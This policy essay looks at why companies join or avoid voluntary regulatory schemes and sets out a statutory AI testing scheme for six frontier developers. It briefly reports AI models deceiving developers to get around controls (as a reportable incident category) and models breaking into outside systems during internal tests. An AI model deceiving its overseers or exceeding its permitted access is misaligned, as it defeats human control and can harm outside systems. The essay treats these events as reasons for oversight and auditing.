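| Cyber disclosure to investors, 2011 | Disclose serious attacks | Unknown | Yes, 2023; disclosure was patchy | None on record | Fear of a falling share price |
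| Cyber incident reports | Tell CISA about attacks | Unknown | Yes, 2022 law, not yet in force; major attacks | None on record | Legal cost and embarrassment |
| Threat indicators, 2015 | Share technical signs of attacks | 135 participants in 2022 | No | None on record | The service was not very useful |
| Pipeline cyber reviews, 2018 | Let officials examine networks | 23 reviews in early 2021 | Yes, 2021; the Colonial attack | None on record | No penalty for waiting |
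| White House AI pledges, 2023 | Test and secure models, publish more | 16 companies | Partly, 2023 to 2025; cause unclear | None on record | Good publicity at low cost |
| Seoul safety frameworks, 2024 | Publish a framework and keep to it | 20 signed, about 12 published | Yes, in two states; cause unclear | None on record | No penalty for not publishing |
| Frontier model testing, 2024 to 2026 | Show officials models before release | Several developers | Not yet; bills in Congress | Sacks did, but no company | Delay to releases |
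| EU code of practice, 2025 | Follow detailed steps to meet the AI Act | 21 companies, plus xAI in part | The law came first | No; Meta and xAI disliked existing terms | Easier compliance |
| White House accord, 2026 | Set up controls, hire an auditor | Six companies | Not yet | Microsoft and Amazon gave no reason | Good publicity at low cost |

### What came before the mandates

Eleven of the nineteen schemes became mandatory, at least in part. In four of these (high-volume chemicals, nanomaterials, children's medicines and disclosure to investors), officials or legislators acted mainly because companies had left gaps. In three others (pipeline reviews, incident reports and trial registration), a disaster or scandal came first. California's exhaust law was the only case where a successful submission brought on the mandate, and there the legislature had written the trigger into the statute.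 The cause is unclear for the greenhouse gas register, the 2023 pledges and the safety frameworks.

Gaps and disasters therefore led to mandates in seven cases, and successful participation did in one. Even if successful participation led to the mandates in all three unclear cases, the count would be seven to four. The sample is small, and some classifications are debatable. Officials who want a mandate also have a reason to blame poor turnout for it. Poor turnout doesn't always lead to a mandate, either. Congress left the sharing of threat indicators voluntary after most participants had stopped taking part.

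Volunteers had more influence on what the mandates contained. EPA used nanomaterial submissions to design its reporting rule, and California's law requires the kind of document that AI companies had already promised to publish. In the joining inequality, participation seems to have affected the cost of a mandate (M1) more than the chance of one (p1).

California's exhaust law fits the ratchet story best, because no carmaker submitted a device before outsiders did. But the carmakers knew that a successful device would bring a mandate, whereas companies in the other schemes had to guess whether regulation would follow.

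### Fear of a law and fear for one's own data

Companies often volunteered when they expected a mandate. They sponsored most high-volume chemicals while EPA was threatening test rules, and drug companies tested medicines in children even though FDA had already proposed requiring it. In the 33/50 programme, the chemical companies that expected the costliest air rules were the most likely to join.

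Companies were more reluctant when officials could use a firm's own information against it. The large American airlines held back their flight data until they had promises about its use, and drug companies avoided genomic studies that might narrow a product's market. Chemical companies withheld thousands of overdue studies until EPA capped the penalties in 1991.

This comparison suggests that the second fear is stronger, but the schemes differed in other ways. Joining 33/50 revealed almost nothing new, and children's studies could earn companies a large reward. The best support comes from changes within a single scheme, such as EPA's offer on overdue studies, where the information stayed the same and the penalty fell.

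### Pressure for regulation across American states

Comparing states avoids some of these differences, because researchers can follow the same chemicals and industries under different degrees of political pressure. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett did this for the 17 chemicals of the 33/50 programme in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (working paper 1998, journal version 2000).

They began with a model in which residents must pay to organise before they can lobby for a law. Suppose a law is worth $50 million to residents after lobbying costs, and organising the campaign costs $20 million. Companies can prevent the campaign with voluntary emissions cuts worth only $30 million to residents. If a public register of emissions lowers the cost of organising to $5 million, companies have to offer cuts worth $45 million. (The full model also allows for the effect of the cuts on the lobbying.) A stronger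 threat therefore produces more voluntary effort, up to a point. If organising becomes very cheap, satisfying residents may become too expensive, and companies then stop volunteering and fight over the law instead.

To test the main prediction, Maxwell and colleagues followed the states from 1987 to 1992 and measured toxic releases per dollar of output in the seven industries responsible for most of the releases. They measured the threat of regulation by membership in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Membership averaged 2.2 per thousand residents and ranged from 0.3 to 8.2.

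Pollution may itself affect membership, for instance if people who care about the environment move to cleaner states. Maxwell and colleagues therefore first predicted each state's membership from features such as education and voting, then tested whether the predicted membership explained releases. One more member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate 0.018 lower, about 5 per cent of the average rate of 0.357. The rate was also falling by 0.033 a year for other reasons, so this difference equalled about half a year of that decline.

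The method works only if education and voting affect pollution solely through membership in environmental groups. That is doubtful because states with many graduates may attract cleaner kinds of factory. Large environmental groups can also press companies through lawsuits and bad publicity, without any new law. The paper described the chemicals as unregulated, but Congress had listed all 17 as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, so companies everywhere had a reason to start cutting pollution.

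States with strong environmental groups had lower releases, the opposite of what we would expect if the prospect of regulation usually made companies hold back. But the study measured a general threat that every company in a state faced, so it could not detect a company that held back because it thought its own cuts would bring the law closer.

The model also predicts that companies take more voluntary action when they can coordinate, because each would otherwise leave the cost to its competitors. Maxwell and colleagues concluded that antitrust law should leave room for such cooperation. The carmakers' case suggests a risk in this advice, since the Justice Department alleged that they had used their cooperation to delay.

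### What happens to firms that report themselves

A company that reports its own violation gives the regulator the evidence for a penalty. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short examined how regulators treated companies after they reported violations. The study followed up Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008), an article on companies that police themselves under a regulator's oversight. Regulators took a self-report as a sign that the company was policing itself well, and moved enforcement effort elsewhere. Companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves also improved their compliance and environmental performance.

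A company that confesses may already have decided to clean up, so the report may not have caused the improvement. For a company weighing whether to report, the more useful finding is that confessing led to less scrutiny from regulators on average, much as Innes and Sam found for members of 33/50. Neither result covers a company whose report reveals something that regulators did not know was a problem, which is the case a developer of a new technology would worry about.

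### Low participation is normal

*Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) reviews the research on why organisations join such programmes and what the programmes achieve. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) uses the same framework, in which a programme's effect is the number of participants multiplied by the average change in each. If a tenth of the firms in an industry join and each cuts its pollution by 5 per cent, the industry's total falls by only 0.5 per cent, assuming the firms are equal in size. An article in the magazine *Resources* (2007) said such programmes could cut energy use or carbon dioxide by roughly 5 per cent at most.

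Most voluntary programmes attract few firms. EPA's Performance Track, which offered members lighter regulation, had about 575 members at its peak in 2008, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. Eleven EPA programmes on greenhouse gases together had about 2,900 business members in 2006. Performance Track drew well under 1 per cent of eligible facilities even though it promised less regulation, so it is hard to treat the poor turnout for nanomaterials as a sign of unusual fear of later regulation.

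Coglianese and Nash explain much of this by what they call a participation paradox. Agencies that offer valuable rewards also set demanding entry conditions, partly to avoid rewarding the wrong firms, so few companies think it worth applying. They had concluded in *Government Clubs* that the rewards were generally too small to make up for these demands. Managers' attitudes matter too. Some saw joining as part of their firm's identity as an environmental leader, and others dismissed the programmes as paperwork. The *Resources* article adds that some programmes with larger incentives and lower barriers had almost universal enrolment.

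A Mexican programme is closer to a safe harbour. Plants that hired outside auditors and fixed the violations the auditors found were exempt from inspections for two years. The programme attracted larger, dirtier plants that regulators had already been fining, so the companies with most to fear from inspectors came forward when they had protection. After the two years, members and non-members were equally likely to be fined, which may count as a success if the members would otherwise have been fined more often.

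Coglianese and Nash found that voluntary programmes work best when firms face the threat of a mandate. They list avoiding the cost of regulation among the main reasons for joining, but do not list fear of bringing on regulation among the reasons for staying out. However, many of the studies they cover compare members with non-members on size, pollution or advertising. Such studies would not detect a belief about future law unless it correlated with one of those features.

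### Companies that held back better products

The clearest field evidence that companies hide ability comes from a mandatory standard for televisions in Japan. It required televisions sold in a future target year to be at least as energy-efficient as the best product on sale in the base year. *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (Gallier and Sturm, 2020) reports that Amano and Ohashi (2018) found manufacturers holding back efficiency so they could keep selling less efficient models.

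Suppose the best set on sale uses 100 watts, and a company could launch one that uses 80. If it launches in the base year, every set sold in the target year, including the company's own cheap models, must use 80 watts or less. If it waits a year, the limit stays at 100. As under California's exhaust law, manufacturers knew in advance how an improvement would change the rule. A voluntary scheme with no such formula gives companies a weaker reason to hold back.

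### Laboratory tests

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what a firm or worker could have done, so they cannot easily tell who is holding back. Charness and colleagues cite interviews from the 1930s in which a worker at a tyre plant said managers cut the pay rate after workers began to earn $12 a day. The workers then kept their earnings to $7, though they could have made much more. In an experiment, the researcher assigns each player's ability and so can see who hides it.

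In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) had Chinese students and managers play a game between firms and the planners who set their targets. Able firms did best by hiding their ability, but players moved towards this strategy only gradually and never completely. Multiplying the payments by five made play more strategic from the start. Managers also played more strategically when the instructions explicitly mentioned planners and managers, but this made little difference to students. In an earlier experiment by Chaudhuri (1998), most able players revealed their ability at once, and those in charge often failed to take advantage of it. Companies with lawyers and long experience of a regulator would probably learn faster than players new to the game.

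Charness and colleagues simplified the game for 159 participants in France. Some played firms that rented out a food stand on a campus, and others played able workers who ran it. A computer played the less able workers, who made up two-thirds of all workers. Every firm charged a low rent for the first week. After seeing the worker's output, the firm chose a low or high rent for the next two weeks.

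An able worker who produced a lot in the first week earned 35 units, but then typically paid the high rent and earned 34, or 69 in total. One who held back earned 22.5, then 70 at the low rent, or 92.5 in total. In practice rounds that ended after the first week, able workers chose high output 93 per cent of the time. When the game continued, they chose it 38 per cent of the time. They were right to be cautious, because firms charged the high rent after 92 per cent of high outputs and 12 per cent of low ones.

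Hiding almost disappeared when either side had a choice of partners. With two firms competing for each worker, able workers always chose high output in the first week. Firms charged the high rent after only 30 per cent of high outputs, and 51 of the 54 able workers who faced it moved to the other firm. With two workers competing for each firm, 88 per cent of able workers still chose high output, since a worker who might lose the job had less reason to protect its future terms. A company dealing with a national regulator is more like the worker with one employer, because it cannot take its domestic business to a different regulator.

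In these games, one player sets the terms for another. Gallier and Sturm tested something closer to a regulatory ratchet. Members of a group repeatedly chose how much money to put into a shared pot that benefited everyone. In one version, nobody could give less than in the previous round, and in another, everyone had to give more each round.

Players under both rules gave less at the start than players without them, and although their contributions rose later, they never made up the difference. In theory, self-interested players should have given the same total either way. Gallier and Sturm attribute the shortfall to a fear of being locked into high contributions while others gave little. The same fear, that competitors will not follow, could keep a company out of a voluntary scheme even if it had no objection to the eventual law.

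Two earlier experiments, by Dorsey (1992) and by Kurzban and colleagues (2001), had found the opposite, that groups gave more when members could raise their pledges but not lower them. In those games, players could adjust their pledges continuously within a round while learning something about what others had pledged, and each round started afresh, so a player could test the others with a small pledge at little risk. Alt, Kesternich and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Minimum Contributions to Counteract the Ratchet Effect*, found that a rising scheme worked better with a binding minimum for the group. A minimum that members could ignore did not help, because cooperative players cut back after others fell short of it.

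Experiments can show that people hold back when they know a good performance will raise their next target, but not how often companies expect the same of a real scheme, where the next step depends on elections, accidents and lobbying.

### Limits of the evidence

The table leaves out schemes that never launched. If officials drop a proposal because companies privately say they will not join, there are no participation figures to study. The draft AI order of May 2026 is a rare case with a public record, because the text leaked and reporters traced the objections. Fear of later rules may have stopped other schemes at this stage, and if so, the table understates the effect of that fear.

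Companies may also misstate their reasons strategically, exaggerating their fear of later rules to win allies or hiding it when they answer their own regulator. The BP executive's private email about the methane partnership avoids both problems, but it is a single case, and it suggests that such fear encourages firms to join.

Turnout can also mislead because it measures how many companies join, not what they disclose. For several schemes, nobody knows how many companies had something to report, so even the share of such companies that joined is uncertain.

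The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the cross-firm studies measured whether a company thought its own participation would make a mandate more likely. They measured the general threat of regulation, or how companies fared after they joined. A researcher could ask executives in confidence, before they decide, how likely they think a mandate is if their company joins and if it stays out.

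## How an AI scheme could earn real participation

All six signatories of the September 2026 accord could meet its first deadlines without disclosing their worst test results. *Real participation* means that a company provides access or information that could embarrass it, and that outsiders can check what it provides. For an AI developer, this might mean letting testers use an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, and sharing the results of failed safety tests as well as successful ones.

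An outside auditor today might well miss something that an AI company was determined to hide. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out serious deception at the highest. The lowest level matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level for the leading companies and think the top two are not yet feasible.

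Seven features of a scheme could make a company more willing to participate openly. Each changes part of the joining inequality, b − c > p1·M1 − p0·M0, which compares what a company gains from the scheme with how much joining raises its expected cost of regulation.

### Limits on using what companies reveal

If testers find that an unreleased model breaks into a simulated hospital network in two of ten attempts, officials could use the result to punish the company, hold back the model or justify a rule for every developer. A use limit can forbid any of these. A ban on penalties lowers the cost of joining (c), and a ban on using the results to write rules lowers the cost of a later mandate (M1).

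In aviation and cybersecurity, the limits on how officials can use firms' data still let them use it to write new rules. That gap would matter more to one of six AI developers, because a single developer might supply most of the evidence for a rule. Instead of banning this use entirely, a law could let officials rely only on weaknesses that testers had found at three or more companies, so that a developer that was alone in discovering a problem would not become the reason for a rule.

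A use limit fails if its exceptions cover what companies most want to protect. No responsible official would promise to ignore a model that was about to cause a disaster. Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, an independent assessor that judged a model to pose an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A limit with this exception would still protect most results, but it would do little to reassure a company with a result alarming enough to trigger it.

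The July bill would also have made developers report "critical safety incidents", including the theft of model weights, a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident involve no harm, and that the deadline for reports was 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier bill. Companies have the strongest reason to keep quiet about harmless incidents, because outsiders would rarely discover them, so a use limit can make the most difference for these reports.

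For this protection to work, the law has to define clearly which incidents it covers, because otherwise a company can't tell whether its report is protected. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises another proposal for leaving terms such as "severe risk" undefined. It also notes that officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress made cyber incident reports compulsory.

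### A custodian with no power over companies

Pilots report safety incidents to NASA, which cannot fine them. An AI scheme could send test results and incident reports to a body that has no power to license or punish developers. This would lower the cost of joining (c), and if the body passed on only general lessons, it would also lower M1. With only six companies, removing names would not be enough to hide who reported, so the body would also have to restrict who sees the data, as MITRE does with airlines' flight data.

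The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes that MITRE and similar federally funded research centres assess the testing of AI models, with the final decision left to the agencies. Liu objects that, under Order 14409, the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on fees from the companies they assess. Liu admits that an extra assessor would take time and money.

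A custodian fails if companies suspect it answers to someone with power over them. The centres Liu names work for the Defense Department, whose NSA makes the decisions under the order, so a developer might doubt that its data would stay with the assessors. Theft is another worry. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

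Private auditors are the main alternative, and the dispute is over who chooses and supervises them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and want standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They also propose an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises the accountants of American public companies. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the July bill for licensing independent assessors instead of fixing technical standards in law, because assessors can adapt as models change.

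Anthropic took a looser approach in a draft bill that leaked in October, which would let evaluators certify themselves (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that these evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued that audits must be compulsory as well as independent, because voluntary transparency goes "only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026).

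### What a no-mandate clause can promise

A no-mandate clause is meant to lower the chance of a mandate if a company joins (p1), but it may cover little. The clause in Order 14409, for example, applies only to the order's own section on frontier models, so officials can still use whatever powers other laws give them.

The government used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was disabling two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the government had ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The government did not publish the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and calls the directive's breadth unprecedented. According to Bloomberg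 Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed US approval to let foreign nationals use the models.

For Anthropic, this was close to a licensing requirement. The clause gave the company no defence because the power came from a statute, not the order. Anthropic could not have sued over the clause anyway, since the order, as printed in the Federal Register, creates no rights enforceable against the government.

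The clause also leaves in place the means of enforcing a mandate. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary in form but stresses the institutions it builds. A later president could keep those institutions and drop the clause.

The government could make the same promise in a contract or a statute, and each would bind different people.

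| Form of promise | What it can cover | Who can undo it | What a company can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | How federal agencies use their discretion | The president or a successor, in a day | Very little |
| Contract | Secrecy, use of that company's data, length of access | Congress, or an agency willing to break the contract | Sue for damages |
| Statute | All of these, plus protection from lawsuits, freedom of information requests and state laws | A later Congress, normally with the president's signature | Ask a court to stop the agency |

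A contract cannot prevent Congress from changing the law, but it can make the change expensive. In the 1980s, American regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to companies that took over failing savings banks. Congress largely abolished that treatment in 1989, and in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and was liable for damages. A testing agreement could work similarly if it set a payment for any use of a company's results outside the agreed purposes. However, no agency would sensibly agree to pay companies if Congress passed a general safety law, and courts seldom award damages for a general law that affects a contract. A contract is therefore better at protecting a company's data than at protecting the company from regulation.

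A statute binds the president and the agencies, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act offered a far stronger promise than the clause in Order 14409. It would have let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have made this procedure the only way any federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. A provisional order would have expired after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would have needed a new finding to renew it. The company could have demanded a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order.

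A later Congress can still repeal these protections or legislate around them, as it did with the 2015 cybersecurity law. But the same inertia that keeps old regulations in place also protects a statutory promise, because undoing it normally takes both chambers and a presidential signature. Companies that fear the regulatory ratchet therefore have more reason to trust protections written into law.

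A clause that covers only some routes to a mandate may not change a company's decision. Suppose a scheme is worth 1 to a company and a mandate would cost it 20. Joining raises the chance of a mandate by ten percentage points, four from the officials who run the scheme and six from Congress or a later president. That adds 2 to the company's expected costs, so it refuses. A clause that fully restrains the officials removes their four points and cuts the added cost to 1.2, which is still more than the scheme is worth. If a shorter review then raises the scheme's value to 1.5, the company joins. Officials may therefore gain more by making a scheme cheaper and protecting its data than by promising that no law will follow, since they cannot keep that promise alone.

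### Rewards for early joiners

A government can reward early joiners now, which raises the benefit of joining (b), or promise to make a later mandate cheaper for them, which lowers M1. Signatories of the EU's code get a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A government could also give companies credit against later duties. If Congress made testing compulsory, for example, it could count the tests a company had already run.

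A credit toward a future mandate is worth most to the companies that most expect one, and the government gives up nothing if no law follows. The credit fails if companies do not trust a later Congress to honour it, or if it rewards work that would not have satisfied the law.

OpenAI (2025) proposed a much larger reward in its advice on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Companies that voluntarily worked with the Commerce Department on testing would get strong protection for their information and an easier route to government contracts. They would also get protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law.

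The exemption would remove binding duties in exchange for voluntary ones. ARI and the other signatories of the September letter urged Congress not to give up strong state laws for weaker federal standards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that states should keep full authority until a strong federal law is in force. The trade looks better for the public if the federal side contains real duties. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, but would have imposed federal rules on the same subjects. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. A scheme that depends on the exemption may never attract the votes it needs.

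Companies also want protection from lawsuits because voluntary practice can become a legal standard without any new statute. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts judging negligence often look at what similar companies do. If five developers test their models for hacking ability, a court may hold a sixth to the same standard. A broad exemption for developers would remove one of the few incentives for care that do not depend on Congress. Brundage and colleagues favour a narrower safe harbour for good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practice.

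Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes to make access to large quantities of advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight. Frontier developers need these chips for training, so none could refuse oversight and still train its most advanced models. Access to the chips would therefore amount to a licence rather than a reward for joining a voluntary scheme.

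### Whether a backstop can replace the promise never to harden

The main objection to promising never to harden a scheme is that the promise removes the threat that makes companies act. If a company believed no mandate would ever come, p1 and p0 would both be zero, and it would join only if the scheme's own benefits outweighed its burdens. Real participation is expensive and embarrassing, so few companies would offer much of it.

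The promise can also protect weak practice for a long time. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, so only a new act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim considers this indefensible given how fast Anthropic expects AI to improve. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the wording on state laws.

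A backstop rule with published triggers keeps the threat of a mandate but tells companies in advance what would bring it on. It raises the probability that a company that stays out will face a mandate (p0). Suppose a mandate would cost a company 20, and the company puts the probability of one at 0.3 if it joins and genuinely participates, but 0.9 if it stays out. It would accept any scheme with a net cost below 12. If it sees only a one in four chance that officials will carry out the threat, p0 falls to 0.45, and it would accept only a net cost below 3.

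The trigger for a mandate has to be failure, not success as in California's exhaust law. Companies can satisfy a trigger based on the number of members by joining in name only. The trigger should instead depend on whether companies gave the access that testers asked for, and someone other than the companies and the officials who want the mandate should judge this.

Officials must also be able to act promptly once a company triggers regulation, which EPA could not do with its chemical test rules. An AI agency would need the authority to require tests and a finished rule ready to apply. A president cannot create that authority by order, so a credible backstop needs a statute. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was considering whether to give the September accord legal force. But it published no conditions, so signatories could not tell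 what would lead to a law or prevent one.

Published triggers can reassure companies that ordinary cooperation will not bring on a mandate, but a disaster still might. No list of triggers would have stopped TSA from regulating pipelines after the Colonial attack. Triggers therefore answer the objection only in part, but they do better than a permanent promise not to regulate, which a disaster would probably break anyway.

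### Starting together

A developer that delays a release for testing loses customers to rivals that do not delay. A scheme that starts only when all the major companies have joined lowers the cost of joining (c), because they all accept the delay at once. It also eases the fear, which Gallier and Sturm found in their experiments, of being stuck with costly promises that others avoid.

Any one company can stop the scheme by refusing to join, so a company that wants no scheme can block it without publicly opposing it. Companies that negotiate joint delays among themselves risk breaking antitrust law, as the American carmakers allegedly did, so the government should set the terms.

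*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models agreements that take effect only if both sides sign. Two developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them and risks losing everything it has gained in a disaster. Developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

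Suppose reckless development is 1.5 times as fast and brings a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Leaving aside the small costs and gains along the way, two careful developers each expect a payoff of 0.5, while two reckless ones each expect 0.375. But a reckless developer facing a careful one expects 0.75 and leaves the careful one with nothing. So both end up reckless, though both would do better if both were careful. At this speed, this happens when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Below that range, the developers do better by being reckless, and above it they choose to be careful anyway.

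Punishing every reckless developer can fix the conflict, but it also discourages racing when the risk is low. Han and colleagues instead let the two developers agree to take precautions, and punish only a developer that signs and breaks the agreement, by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty, but a rival that would have kept the agreement now races against it. In the example, a developer that refuses expects 0.375 instead of the 0.5 it would have earned by signing. Careful development therefore spreads when the risk is moderate, and developers still race when it is low. The results hold whether the rival or an outside institution imposes the punishment. If the punishment is weak, some developers sign and cheat.

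The results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, everyone can see who broke the agreement, and the penalty quickly slows the cheat down. A disaster harms only the developer that caused it, so racing counts as desirable in cases where the public might strongly disagree. Developers can make only one promise, to take precautions, so none can protect itself with vague wording. The results support conditional starts and penalties for broken promises, but the model has no legislature that might turn the agreement into law, so it can't show whether fear of that would stop companies from signing.

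### Dates for expiry and review

A scheme or mandate with an expiry date ends unless Congress acts, whereas an ordinary rule continues until somebody repeals it. Suppose a mandate would cost a company 4 a year for five years, or 20 in total, and joining the voluntary scheme makes the mandate ten percentage points more likely. Joining then adds an expected cost of 2. If the mandate instead expires after three years, its total cost falls to 12 whether or not the company joins, and the expected cost of joining falls to 1.2.

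The short extensions of the 2015 cybersecurity law showed that a scheme should keep its protections for information companies have already given, even when its duties lapse. Still, a company may wait for a scheme to expire, or Congress may renew it out of habit.

A review every two years would also be slow for models that change within months. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, with new reviews after a major release or a serious incident. This makes the findings more reliable but costs companies more than reviews on fixed dates.

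### A worked scheme for six companies

Suppose Congress wanted six frontier developers to submit their models for testing before release. It could combine the seven features in one statute, because only a statute can protect the companies' information from other agencies and impose tests on those that stay out. The three main bills would instead regulate frontier developers directly. The terms might be these:

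- Each company gives testers a new model 30 days before anyone outside the company can use it, including a version without safeguards and the company's own test results.
- A federally funded research centre runs the tests and keeps the results. It publishes the dates, whether the company gave all the access the testers asked for, and a summary of the weaknesses once the company has had time to fix them.
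- Agencies may not use the results to penalise a company, and may use them for new rules only if the same weakness appeared at three or more companies. There is one exception, for a model that poses an imminent danger to life or essential services.
- The scheme itself authorises no licensing.
- If Congress later makes testing compulsory, each test under the scheme counts towards the new duty.
- The scheme starts when five of the six companies have joined, so no single company can block it.
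- A finished rule, published in advance, requires the same tests of any company that stays out once the scheme has started, or that twice withholds access in a year. An independent panel decides whether it did.
- The scheme and the rule expire after four years, with a public review after two, but the limits on using past results do not expire.

The rule applies only to the company that triggers it, so the others don't bear the consequences of its refusal and it cannot free-ride on them. The rule takes effect only after five companies have joined, and companies might still stall before then. Congress could address this by applying the rule to all six companies if fewer than five joined within a year.

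The usefulness of the 30 days would depend on testing capacity. At the pace Chilson described, six releases in three months, testers would be handling two models at a time on average, and more when releases came close together. If they ran out of time, the company could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology makes the same point about a proposal for compulsory tests, which would bind developers only as far as the testing centre could keep up.

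Suppose testing costs a company 4 in staff time and delay and brings 1 in goodwill, so b − c is −3. Staying out means a mandate that would cost 20. The table uses invented figures to show how the company's decision depends on what it believes.

| What the company believes | p0 | p1 | M1 | Expected cost that joining adds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the protections nor the backstop will hold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 24 | 4.4 | Refuses |
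| Only the protections will hold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 | −2 | Refuses |
| Only the backstop will hold | 0.9 | 0.6 | 24 | −3.6 | Joins |
| Both will hold | 0.9 | 0.5 | 16 | −10 | Joins |

The protections alone do not get the company to join here, because the testing costs more than the protections save. The backstop alone gets it to join, but the company still expects its results to make a later law more expensive, so it has a reason to give the testers as little as it can without triggering the rule. Adding the protections makes companies more willing to be open once they have joined.

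Outsiders could catch some kinds of cheating. Once a model was on sale, researchers could test it for abilities missing from the published summary, which might reveal that the company had given the testers a weaker version. They could not check a model that the company kept for its own use. The models that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026 did so during the companies' own tests, so a scheme that begins 30 days before release could have missed them. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use for this reason, and the SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal use. Covering internal use would make the scheme more useful but also more burdensome for companies, since they guard these models most closely.

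After a serious accident, Congress might make testing compulsory even if the six companies had cooperated well. The no-mandate clause and the published triggers would then no longer protect them. The credit for past tests would still lower their costs, as long as Congress honoured it.
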